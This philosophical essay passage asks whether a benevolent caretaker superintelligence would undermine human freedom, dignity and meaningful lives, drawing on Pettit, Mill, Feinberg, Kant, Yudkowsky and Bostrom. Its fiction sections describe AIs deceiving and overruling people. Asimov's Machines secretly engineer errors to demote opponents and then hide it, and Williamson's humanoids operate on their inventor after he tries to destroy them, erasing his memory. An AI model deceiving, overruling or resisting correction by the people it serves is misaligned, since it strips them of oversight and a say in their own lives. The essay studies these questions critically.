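The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with having a master. In a 2023 book that Pettit discusses at length, Kolodny argues that the most objectionable thing about slavery and caste is ranking below another person, which he calls subordination. Subordination exists only if people register it, which means that the stronger person uses the power or enjoys having it, or the weaker one submits. It is less bad, and perhaps not bad at all, when it is brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life.

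The two theories differ on what would solve Nora's problem. On Kolodny's, as Pettit reads it, the problem ends if Torvald is entirely goodwilled and perhaps regrets the power the law gives him, or if Nora refuses to submit. On Pettit's, somebody has to change the law. By Kolodny's standard, a caretaker AI that was courteous, took no pleasure in its position and avoided using its power might subordinate nobody. The protector god would probably do even better by that standard, because people who doubt that it exists can hardly be servile towards it.

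Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can rank above or below one another in this sense, so he thinks it is a category mistake to call someone the inferior of a state or a company. He still has a complaint against states, because "when the robes and badges are stripped away" there are other people underneath. If an AI replaced all the officials, and its makers had really given up control, there would be no people behind the state for anyone to be inferior to. Kolodny's theory might then favor a caretaker over a human government.

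This looks like a weakness in the theory. Banks's Minds gossip, make jokes and feel guilty about old love affairs, so it would be strange to deny that a passenger can rank below the ship just because the ship is not a natural person.

Kolodny objects that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable. If domination depends on what others *could* do, your neighbors already dominate you, because they could overpower you if they all got together. Pettit replies by distinguishing the possibility that your neighbors will form a gang from a gang's ability to attack you. Until they form one, no gang exists that has this ability. He compares them to drivers, who jointly keep to the rules of the road but have no plan that would let them jointly attack cyclists.

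His reply also explains what building a caretaker would change. Until one is built, a superintelligence with power over everyone is only a possibility, and people should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is. Once the caretaker exists, it is able to interfere with people, and on Pettit's view they have lost some freedom even if it never does.

A comparison of two hypothetical superintelligences helps show which of the two wrongs the critics of caretakers have in mind. One thinks people are stupid and tells them so every day, but is sealed in a room and can do nothing else, while the other is courteous but could overrule anyone. Sparrow would presumably much rather live with the first, which suggests that Pettit is right and the main complaint is about power. But Sparrow also complains that people could never be a superintelligence's equals, and that would be true even of the one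 in the sealed room. The blow to people's self-worth that Minsky's colleagues expected would remain too, because the machine would be just as intelligent without its power.

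## Whether being cared for is compatible with dignity

A caretaker AI can dominate people without ever interfering with them. The objection from dignity is mainly about cases where it does interfere, out of kindness, to stop someone from making a mistake. Hardly anyone minds when parents do this to small children, but most adults would find it insulting, even from someone who turned out to be right, and it isn't obvious why.

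### Soft and hard paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, you act paternalistically toward someone if you interfere with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will be good for them. A lie can be paternalistic even if it doesn't force anyone to do anything, as when a doctor tells a widow that her husband died instantly, though he drowned slowly in his car.

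Much of what a caretaker AI would do is not paternalistic. When it blocks a chemist's order for the ingredients of a nerve agent, it protects other people from the chemist. But closing a motorcycle factory to protect riders would be paternalistic, even though the order applies to the factory's owners, because the riders know the risk and accept it.

A soft paternalist interferes with a person's choice only when the person is ignorant of the facts or has lost control, for example through panic, whereas a hard paternalist may also override an informed choice. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

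Sealing Rosa's poisoned spring until she has read the laboratory report would be soft paternalism, while sealing it for good after she has read it and refused to stop drinking from the spring would be hard paternalism.

An AI following CEV would defend itself by saying that a wiser Rosa would agree. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging someone mistaken by a standard within their own point of view, which includes their "ideal" self, from judging them by a wholly outside standard. CEV uses an internal standard, which is more respectful than imposing a stranger's values on Rosa but is still hard paternalism.

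A superintelligence could use soft paternalism to justify overruling anyone. Everyone is ignorant compared with such a machine, so if a choice is informed only when the person knows all that the AI knows, nobody ever makes an informed choice, and the AI can always claim to be correcting a misunderstanding. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used a less demanding standard. As *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains, he thought the law had a good reason to prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct was "less than substantially voluntary", which leaves room for choices that are not perfectly informed. Rosa needs to know that the water contains arsenic and roughly what ten years of drinking it will do to her, but she doesn't need to know the biochemistry.

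### Mill and the best judge

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the most famous attack on hard paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in it, one about consequences and one about the absolute value of free choice. He thinks the argument about consequences can establish only a presumption against interfering.

Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider does, so when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly". If an official were right in only one out of ten disagreements with a citizen about what would be good for the citizen, leaving people alone would clearly be the better policy. But a caretaker AI that had known the citizen since birth, and had studied billions of other people, might be right nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, it should usually be allowed to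 overrule the citizen.

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, points out that this argument treats a person's right to decide as a means to that person's own good. Mill accepted that the right would have exceptions, and would have stopped someone from selling himself into slavery. Such exceptions are rare enough to ignore with human officials, but could become the norm with a superintelligence.

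Mill also argued that judgment and self-control develop only through use, so people need the freedom to make even foolish choices. Feinberg calls this the "moral muscles" argument. It holds up better, since a machine can't develop a person's judgment for them. But a caretaker could take this into account by leaving people free whenever freedom was good for them. It might let a woman lose her savings on a bad investment at 25, because she would learn from it, and stop her at 60, because she would never recover. The legal scholar Pope counts the best judge argument and the developmental value of choice among the four strongest standard objections to hard paternalism. A superintelligence could largely answer both just by knowing more.

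Mill's defenders could say that being respected as an independent agent is itself part of a person's good. A caretaker that agreed would interfere less, because it would count every interference as a harm to the person, but it would still decide whether the benefits outweighed that harm.

### Feinberg, Kant and whose life it is

Feinberg prefers an argument that doesn't depend on who knows best. He compares a person to a country such as Peru, which has the exclusive right to govern its own territory and would keep that right even if its neighbors could govern it better. A person is likewise entitled to make their own decisions, even bad ones, about their body, privacy and property, and about at least the most important matters in their life, such as what work to do and whether to marry.

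Feinberg describes a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work in the morning. He could be improving his mind instead, and his colleagues are sad for him, but how he spends his evenings is up to him. Feinberg thinks interfering with him would be as preposterous as invading a country for neglecting its culture.

Superintelligence does not weaken this argument. Even if the AI knows exactly what drinking is doing to the bachelor's liver and how he would have spent his evenings sober, the choice is still his because it is his liver.

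Feinberg also distinguishes sovereignty from local autonomy. Britain might let Scotland manage some of its own affairs and later take those powers back, whereas a sovereign state governs itself by right. A caretaker AI that lets people run their own lives for as long as it sees fit gives them only local autonomy. Pettit would object to that too, but Feinberg's theory condemns each interference as well, however small. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than a squadron of fighter jets over its capital.

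Taken literally, this would rule out compulsory seat belts. Feinberg suggests that liberals who accept seat belt laws should limit the area a person controls to critical decisions, instead of permitting small intrusions into a larger one. This seems sensible, since few people feel insulted by a seat belt law, but almost everyone would if a machine vetoed their marriage.

Feinberg admits that he can't prove people are sovereign, and hopes the idea will fit how readers already think about themselves. Readers who don't see themselves that way could instead weigh autonomy against well-being in each case, and for them the AI's abilities matter a great deal. Sparing the bachelor a few hangovers would not justify overruling him, but giving him thirty more healthy years might.

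Immanuel Kant reached a conclusion like Feinberg's about governments. *Theory and Practice* describes a ruler as benevolent as a father, whose subjects have to rely on his judgment about how they should be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" because the subjects have no rights left, which could be true however well the ruler treated them. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that Kant contrasted this kind of rule with "patriotic" government, which treats citizens as independent people who can work out their own happiness.

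Adults could still make and revise plans even if, as a defender of caretakers might reply, they would be like children next to a superintelligence. That ability is what mattered in Cochrane's argument about pets. Similarly, a club chess player facing a grandmaster is hopelessly outclassed but still chooses their own moves.

### Tocqueville's mild power

Even if no single interference seriously wronged anyone, thousands of them might change what people are like. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville imagined a government that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would watch over people, supply their pleasures, and be glad for them to enjoy themselves. Unlike a parent who prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep people in childhood forever.

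In *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant partly blames people for their dependence on guardians. The guardians have made independence look dangerous, but people also find it convenient to rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. A superintelligence could do all three jobs well. Kant urges people to have the courage to use their own understanding, but this advice is harder to follow when the guardian's understanding is much better, since ignoring an excellent doctor, for example, is usually foolish rather than courageous.

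Whether care makes adults childish is partly a question of fact, and some of the evidence is encouraging. For generations the Danish government has paid for schools, hospitals and pensions, and more than 80 percent of Danes still vote in national elections. But Danes choose that government, and it doesn't supervise what they eat. Tocqueville's warning applies more to an AI that manages the details of people's days than to one that pays their medical bills.

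### Worth, standing and self-respect

The claim that a caretaker would take away human dignity could mean several things. It is false if dignity means the inherent worth of every person, because nobody can take that away. A torturer fails to respect his victim's worth, but the victim is worth just as much afterward. A caretaker could also fail to respect people's worth, but it could not reduce it.

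Dignity can also mean recognized standing, which exists only if others treat a person as someone whose word counts. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron compares it to a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. When Rosa says no and the AI seals her spring anyway, it denies her that standing by treating her refusal as less than an adult's. One could reply that the AI overrules everybody, so she has not fallen below her neighbors, who respect her as much as before. That is some comfort, but she used to decide what she drank, and she doesn't regain that power when her neighbors lose theirs too.

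Self-respect is a person's sense that they matter and that their aims are worth pursuing. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a "Deferential Wife", who gladly serves her husband in everything and doesn't appreciate that her wishes count as much as his. People who grew up with an AI that always overruled them for excellent reasons might also come to think that their own wishes count for less. Others might keep their self-respect, as many enslaved people did.

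A caretaker can damage a person's standing without affecting their self-respect. If it secretly filters Rosa's water underground, she will feel the same as before, but she has had no say in the matter. A tactless caretaker could instead damage her self-respect but not her standing, by telling her every day that she is a fool and then letting her drink the unfiltered water.

### Kittay and MacIntyre on dependence

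Needing care is not undignified in itself. In *Love's Labor* (1999), the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who had severe cognitive disabilities and needed help with almost everything. Kittay argues that political philosophers pictured society as an agreement among independent adults, and forgot that each of those adults was "some mother's child" and had survived only because somebody looked after them. She thinks a just society must support both the people who need care and the people who give it.

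Alasdair MacIntyre makes a similar case in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). People depend on others in infancy, in illness and usually in old age, and they learn to think for themselves only because parents and teachers take the trouble to teach them. MacIntyre criticizes Aristotle's ideal of the "great-souled" man, who is ashamed to receive help and prefers to remember the help he has given. MacIntyre thinks receiving care well requires virtues, such as being able to show gratitude without resentment.

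This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it would be degrading for a machine to feed or house them, but it doesn't answer Rosa, who can be grateful for the AI's help and still object to it sealing her spring. A man who is paralyzed from the neck down may need assistants to wash him, dress him and drive him to work, but still decide for himself when to get up and whom to marry. A healthy man whose AI keeps vetoing his plans needs much less help, but has a better reason to complain that it undermines his dignity.

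Even if humanity depended on a caretaker permanently, that alone couldn't make the dependence degrading. Kittay's daughter Sesha was dependent all her life, and Kittay insists that her worth was equal to anyone's. Most people, though, give care as well as receive it. A woman whose parents fed her may later feed her own children, and eventually her parents. Under a caretaker AI, people could still look after each other, but humanity as a whole might have nothing to give the AI in return. Kittay says that Sesha gave a great deal in affection, and perhaps people could do the same for an AI that enjoyed their company, as Banks's Minds do.

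It matters more that everyone would depend on the same caretaker. When one person needs care, others can notice her bruises, complain to the manager or move her to a better home. Kittay could speak up for her daughter. If the whole species depended on one AI, nobody could do this for anyone else. On the other hand, people often feel ashamed of needing help because everyone around them seems to manage without it, and under a shared caretaker everyone would need help. Shared dependence might therefore be easier on people's self-respect but leave their standing less secure.

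### What makes care respectful

Good carers already know a lot about helping adults without insulting them. Suppose an 85-year-old woman who has fallen twice wants to keep walking to the shop alone. A respectful carer tells her how likely another fall is and what it could do to her. The carer asks why the walk matters, may learn that she would accept a stick but not a companion, and then lets her go. Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, called this "the dignity of risk" in 1972.

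A caretaker AI could do all of this, probably with more patience than an overworked nurse. Its reasons might sometimes be too complicated for anyone to follow, but people mostly need to hear what is likely to happen, what else they could do and how sure the AI is.

Asking people what they want is respectful only if their answers can change what happens. A caretaker that consulted everyone and then carried out its existing plan regardless of their answers would show people no more respect than one that never asked.

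Caretakers could differ most in how much risk they allow. One might stop people from harming each other and protect them from asteroids and epidemics, but let each adult decide which risks to take when only they could be harmed. It would still be a caretaker, because it would overrule people, but it would never practice hard paternalism. Feinberg's argument from sovereignty would therefore not apply to it, though critics of domination would still have an objection.

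An AI could also get people to choose what it wanted without removing any options, by changing how it presented them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such methods "nudges" and recommend them as a way to help people reach their own goals. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is painting the lines on a road closer together before a sharp bend, so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down. Nudges seem mild partly because they often fail. If an AI knew someone so well that its nudges worked 99 times in 100, the freedom to choose otherwise would be worth much less. To be respectful, the AI would at least have to tell people that it was nudging them.

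### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) is about hard paternalism without limits. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town under orders "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They soon decide driving is too dangerous for people. Underhill, who sells robots, finds that he can't open the doors in his own house. The humanoids take away his wife Aurora's kitchen knives, sewing needles and candy, and then her novels, because the characters in them are unhappy. They consider wooden blocks too hard to play with. On other planets, they have used brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis on people who remained unhappy.

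For most of the story, the humanoids' benevolence fails, and Mill's argument about the best judge is enough to condemn them. Aurora ends up in tears, so they have plainly misjudged what is good for her, and a caretaker with better sense would give back the knives. The ending is harder to condemn on these grounds. Sledge, the humanoids' inventor, tries to destroy their central brain and fails. They operate on him, remove his memory of having built them, and tell Underhill that they have cured Sledge of a tumor. He wakes up cheerful and thinks that whoever designed the humanoids did a wonderful job.

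Sledge is better off if judged by how he feels. Explaining what is wrong with the operation requires Feinberg's claim that Sledge's mind was his own, or Kant's claim that he was more than a thing to make happy. Persson and Savulescu's God Machine also alters minds, but only to stop people from seriously harming others. The humanoids have a similar motive for operating on Sledge, who had just tried to destroy them, but they have treated many other people only for being unhappy.

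The humanoids are surprisingly careful to get consent. They offer a free trial, which Aurora accepts, and they ask Underhill to sign over his property. When he refuses, their competition ruins his business and the bank takes it. Sledge agrees to their care only when he is dying on the floor and has no reasonable way to refuse.

Sledge also has what looks like Feinberg's personal territory. He built the humanoids so that they could not touch him or enter his home unless he asked. But this immunity gave him only local autonomy, because the humanoids put protecting their orders first and overpowered him when he tried to change them.

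### "The Evitable Conflict"

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four computers called Machines run the world economy, and there are no more wars. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal in Mexico that is two months late. He discovers that the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions.

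The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing the errors on purpose, to move their opponents out of important jobs with as little harm as possible. Vrasayana, a factory owner, loses his business and becomes an engineer at the plant that replaced it, with less pay and responsibility. When Byerley asks one of the Machines about the errors, it answers that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks the Machines are hiding the truth because it might make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

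The Machines demote Vrasayana to protect everyone else, so the demotion isn't paternalistic. Their secrecy is paternalistic, because they withhold something important from people for those people's own good. The secrecy does protect people's self-respect. One regional official calls his Machine a laborsaving device, another says it is only a tool, and both are proud of how much they wrongly believe still depends on human beings.

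The secrecy does more harm to Francisco Villafranca, the engineer whose section of the canal caves in. He insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time, but nobody believes him. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth. He quits, and his colleagues remember him for blaming a computer for his own mistake. The Machines have damaged his reputation as well as his say in the future.

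Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, and Calvin replies, "It never had any, really," because people were always at the mercy of the weather, the economy and war. This is a fair point about control, but the Machines have considered people's wishes and set them aside, which a storm cannot do. Calvin's reply also overlooks the many decisions that people did make, such as founding the Society for Humanity.

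The human alternative in the story is not very respectful either, and it would treat the Society's members less gently than the Machines do. Before Calvin explains what is happening, Byerley intends to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make applicants for important jobs swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this would mean giving up some basic civil liberties.

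Most people would much rather live in Asimov's world than in Williamson's, and if dignity were only self-respect, they would have little to complain about in Asimov's. Williamson's Underhill has lost his self-respect, since he ends the story assuring a humanoid that he is perfectly happy so that it won't operate on him. But he at least knows what has happened to him, whereas Asimov's citizens can't object to their arrangement because nobody has told them about it.

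The Machines may have been right that the truth would hurt. Doctors face a similar problem with genetic tests, which can reveal an incurable disease, and many ask patients beforehand how much they want to know. The Machines could have asked humanity the same question before they took over.

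## Whether life under a caretaker could have meaning

Unlike Asimov's Machines, a caretaker AI could tell people the truth and let each adult take whatever risks they liked, but people might still wonder what their efforts were for.

People who call such a life meaningless could mean that it lacks any of three things: being needed, achieving things by one's own effort, and having a part in shaping humanity's future. A person can have one of these without the others. Hospitals need a donor with a rare blood type, but giving blood takes him little effort. A marathon runner achieves something that nobody needs. A voter in a referendum helps to shape the future without doing anything difficult, and she isn't needed, since the result would almost certainly be the same without her.

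### "Amputation of Destiny"

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) compares Banks's Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her, and he had gathered an army before the children arrived. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without Aslan, who takes the role of main character from the children, and that the Minds do the same to the Culture's people.

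Yudkowsky objects that the Minds are far better than people at everything that matters to the galaxy. They don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Laws against manipulating people, as the Minds manipulated Gurgeh, would not solve this problem, because even a Mind that never lied to anyone would still be far more capable than people. Banks more or less agrees, since he says that people hate to feel useless and offers Contact's good works as a remedy.

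Yudkowsky argues that rescuing people cannot give life in the Culture a lasting purpose, because eventually nobody will be left to rescue. He also sees little point in rescuing people into the Culture if its way of life isn't worth living for its own sake. He says the humans in Contact, who do this work, have only "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash".

This is a good objection to invented roles that are supposed to be useful. Suppose Diziet Sma joined Contact to save lives, and then learned that her ship had delayed a rescue to give her something to do. She should be horrified, because people died so that she could have a sense of purpose. But the objection does not apply to a goalkeeper, who never thought that the world needed her to stop goals.

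Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences off people's "playing field" or creating people with a different emotional makeup, who would not mind being overshadowed. The second option looks a lot like domestication, though he means it for newly created people. He would like existing people to grow gradually into Minds. A commenter on the post replied that somebody will want to grow much faster than everyone else, and the first human to become a Mind could make the rest superfluous just as a machine would. Anything that limited how fast people grew would have to be powerful enough to restrain a Mind, so people would have a caretaker again.

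### The same life without the Minds

Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would prefer the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without the Minds. An imaginary critic objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the critic has just admitted the Minds are a necessary evil.

Many people would probably choose the life without Minds. But if the Culture's simpler machines still did the routine work, nobody would need a human baker or bus driver any more than before. Some people would have to take over the Minds' planning, but there would not be enough of it to occupy thirty trillion people. Mountains would be as hard to climb as before. The main gain would be that humans made the decisions about war, other civilizations and what to build next. Yudkowsky's question is therefore a better test of whether people care about shaping the future than of whether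 they care about being useful.

The choice is also too easy because the question is framed with the same quality of life either way. Another commenter argued that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. A fairer question is whether you would accept, say, a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic war every century in return for having humans in charge. Someone could still say yes, but the choice would be harder.

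In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the first superintelligence should, if possible, have no conscious experience. It would then be a tool and not a character, so humans could keep the main role. This might help with human status, but it makes no difference to achievement, because a superintelligence would make human effort equally unnecessary whether or not it was conscious.

### Difficulty and competence

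Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory of achievement from her book. An achievement is a process that leads to some product, and the process must be difficult and competent. Climbing Everest counts, but flying to the top does not. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement excludes someone who struggles toward a goal with no idea what he is doing, but it allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

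An achievement need not produce anything valuable. Climbing a mountain can be one, even though nobody benefits much from having a person at the top. Bradford thinks difficult activity is good for people because it exercises the will, one of the most characteristic human capacities, while competence exercises reason, another. As evidence, she points out that people bake bread and brew beer as hobbies even though they could easily buy better.

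If Bradford is right, a caretaker would leave most achievements intact. It would take away those whose products also matter, such as curing a disease, because it would have cured the disease already. One of Bradford's examples is washing clothes with a washboard, which is an achievement because it is difficult, though she says people have better ones to pursue. Under a caretaker, fewer of those better achievements would remain, so washing clothes this way would rank higher among the ones left.

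*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford relies too heavily on the will, and that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. This view seems to better explain the achievement of a violinist who has practiced a hard piece until it is easy. If it is right, people would also have more to achieve under a caretaker, because they could exercise their taste or imagination without making life harder than it had to be.

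Secret help from a caretaker would take more meaning away from people's achievements than open help would. A climber who knows that the caretaker will catch her if she falls has still made the climb herself. If Tegmark's protector god secretly steadies a loose rock, she made the climb partly with its help, and she can never be sure that she made any other climb without it.

### Nozick's machines

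In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine". You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and have whatever experiences you chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel. While inside, you believe they are real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If he was right, a caretaker couldn't replace achievement just by giving everyone the feeling of it.

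People's refusal may partly reflect attachment to the lives they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, slightly under half chose to stay in it. The same attachment may influence answers to Yudkowsky's question, because someone born in the Culture might not want to lose the Minds.

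Unlike Nozick's experience machine, a caretaker would act in the real world, so a child it cured would really be well. It is closer to his "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result you would have produced yourself. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us". If a man asked the caretaker to reconcile him with his brother, it might do so perfectly, but he would not have called his brother himself.

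### Playing games forever

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games would be enough to give life meaning. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything on request and nobody has troubles. Someone there who built a house instead of getting one instantly would be playing a carpentry game. A scientist who refused to look up the answer would be playing a science game. People could go on doing nearly everything they do now, as long as they enjoyed it for its own sake.

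Suits saw that some people could not bear this. His hero, the Grasshopper, predicts that they would persuade themselves that handmade houses were better than machine-made ones, and that scientists needed to solve old problems again. Eventually they would ban the machines and forget that they had ever been playing.

People still enjoy chess, although computers play it better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and Chess.com reached 100 million members in 2022. But chess players also have lives outside the game, where other people depend on them, so their example does not show that anyone could enjoy a life made up entirely of games that machines play better.

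John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that such a life could be good. He accepts that automation may cut the link between human effort and most of the good things in the world. He proposes that people give up work gladly and turn to games and virtual worlds. He calls an activity "virtual", roughly, when the stakes are low and people know it, so a football match can qualify as well as a computer simulation. The players have real skills and friendships, and can treat each other well or badly.

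Games avoid most of Nozick's objection because the players know where they are and make their own moves. But Danaher needs the games to have low stakes, so they can't give people a say in humanity's future. A player could spend years reforming the constitution of an imaginary republic without affecting how her own society is run.

### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case. It distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they make even people's private efforts unnecessary (see Hammerton's 2024 review). Under deep redundancy, tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, and an AI could edit a new language into your brain. In remarks quoted by The Independent, Bostrom suggests that parents might slightly harm their children by looking after them personally.

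An obedient superintelligence could also make people redundant in this way, so the objection is mostly to abundance, not to being overruled. Under a caretaker, however, people could not vote to return to their earlier way of life.

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. People could have enormous pleasure, experience things more richly, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt an "artificial purpose", such as climbing Everest. The last ring, "sociocultural entanglement", covers caring for someone you love or making them a gift by hand. It is the most useful reply to Yudkowsky's complaint that people would not be needed. If a grandmother wants a scarf that her grandson has knitted, a superintelligence cannot supply one. Such purposes can survive any technology, but only while people go on wanting things from each other, and the grandmother might come to prefer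 the AI's conversation to her grandson's visits.

Hammerton describes a harder problem, which comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not do this. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough, and proposes a theory of meaning under which it could be. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals, or say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Most people like to spend an evening loving and appreciating something good, such as a concert, but many would want to do something else the next day.

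### Whether anyone has to be indispensable

Hardly anyone is indispensable now. If a nurse moves to another city, the hospital hires someone else, and nobody concludes that her work was meaningless. This may seem to imply that her work would be just as meaningful if a machine could do it.

Being replaceable by a caretaker may differ from being replaceable by another person. A hospital can do without any particular nurse but not without nurses, so when one leaves, someone else has to take her place. Under a caretaker, nobody might have to. Suppose a lifeguard pulls a child out of the sea, and a machine would have done it a second later. She still saved the child, and the parents should thank her. But if she knew the machine was always there, she might reasonably ask why she was spending every summer on the beach.

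Mathematicians are already asking a similar question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many younger researchers wonder whether a career in mathematics still makes sense. Klainerman replies that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that proofs are only a way to check discoveries. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

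Klainerman also doubts that AI will invent new concepts as Galois did. A superintelligence would, so this part of the reply doesn't apply to a caretaker. The part about understanding is stronger. An AI might explain Galois's theory more clearly than any teacher, but students would still have to do the thinking themselves, at least until the brain editing Bostrom describes became possible. A mathematician who wanted to understand would therefore lose much less than one who wanted to be first.

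Comparative advantage offers another way for people to stay useful. Commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* imagine a Mind that can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a person who can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should make a widget and free the Mind to make two more gadgets. One commenter objected that the matter in a human body could go toward building another Mind. That would be a serious problem with an indifferent AI, but a benevolent caretaker would support the person anyway, so the two extra gadgets are a real gain. However, they raise the Mind's output by only 0.1 percent, and the figure would be far smaller for a real superintelligence.

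### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, a programmer called Lawrence builds an AI, Prime Intellect, that follows Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. It discovers how to control matter, cures everyone, and grants almost any wish. Nobody can die permanently. Caroline, who was old and dying before the change, is young again and hates it. She passes the time by arranging violent deaths for herself, after which Prime Intellect revives her.

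Williams's novel challenges the view that a caretaker only has to be generous. In his commentary on it, he says that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy finishing a task because it changes them. He used to know card counters who had mastered blackjack so completely that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The novel's characters are angry because they can no longer grow in any way that interests them.

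The novel also contains some evidence against this. In one chapter, Caroline has to build a craft to get away from a ship. She expects the job to take years and plans it carefully, so an artificial obstacle apparently can absorb her for a while. But she can't change the arrangement itself. Early on, Prime Intellect tells a questioner that it would have to turn itself off if someone with the authority ordered it to. Later, even Lawrence cannot repair it. Williams calls this Lawrence's real failure, and it suggests that Caroline suffers at least as much from having no say in the future as from having nothing to do.

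Near the end of Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the caretaker breaks down, and Caroline and Lawrence find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal. Each day seems worth working for because they cannot be sure of another. Danger may make a day feel precious, but it also kills people who were already enjoying their lives. The story is also fiction, and people who really have lived without medicine have usually been very glad to get it.

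Williams mentions another possible reading, in which Prime Intellect created the empty world to keep people happy in the long run. Caroline's new purpose would then depend on a deception, and he expects she would be furious if she found out. She would still have learned a real skill by surviving, but she would have been wrong about what would happen if she failed. If people like Caroline can find meaning only when they believe their lives are at stake, a caretaker that refuses to let them die must either lie to them or leave them unhappy.

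### What happens when AI does the task

Researchers can't run an experiment on life under a superintelligence, but they have measured what happens to people after a chatbot does some of their work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while working through a series of problems, and others had no AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

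| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by letting the AI answer. The second experiment fixed that flaw and found a smaller drop in correct answers, while the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain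 the higher score.

The sessions took about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Few participants can have cared much about fractions. The results still count slightly against Suits's view, because his utopians have to keep choosing the hard way when an easy one is available, and the participants became less willing to try after a short time with the easy one.

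Motivation may also suffer. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did tasks such as writing emails, with or without AI. When people who had used AI moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The tasks were short, and participants rated their own motivation and boredom. The results may show only that a task like writing an email feels dull right after using AI for a similar one.

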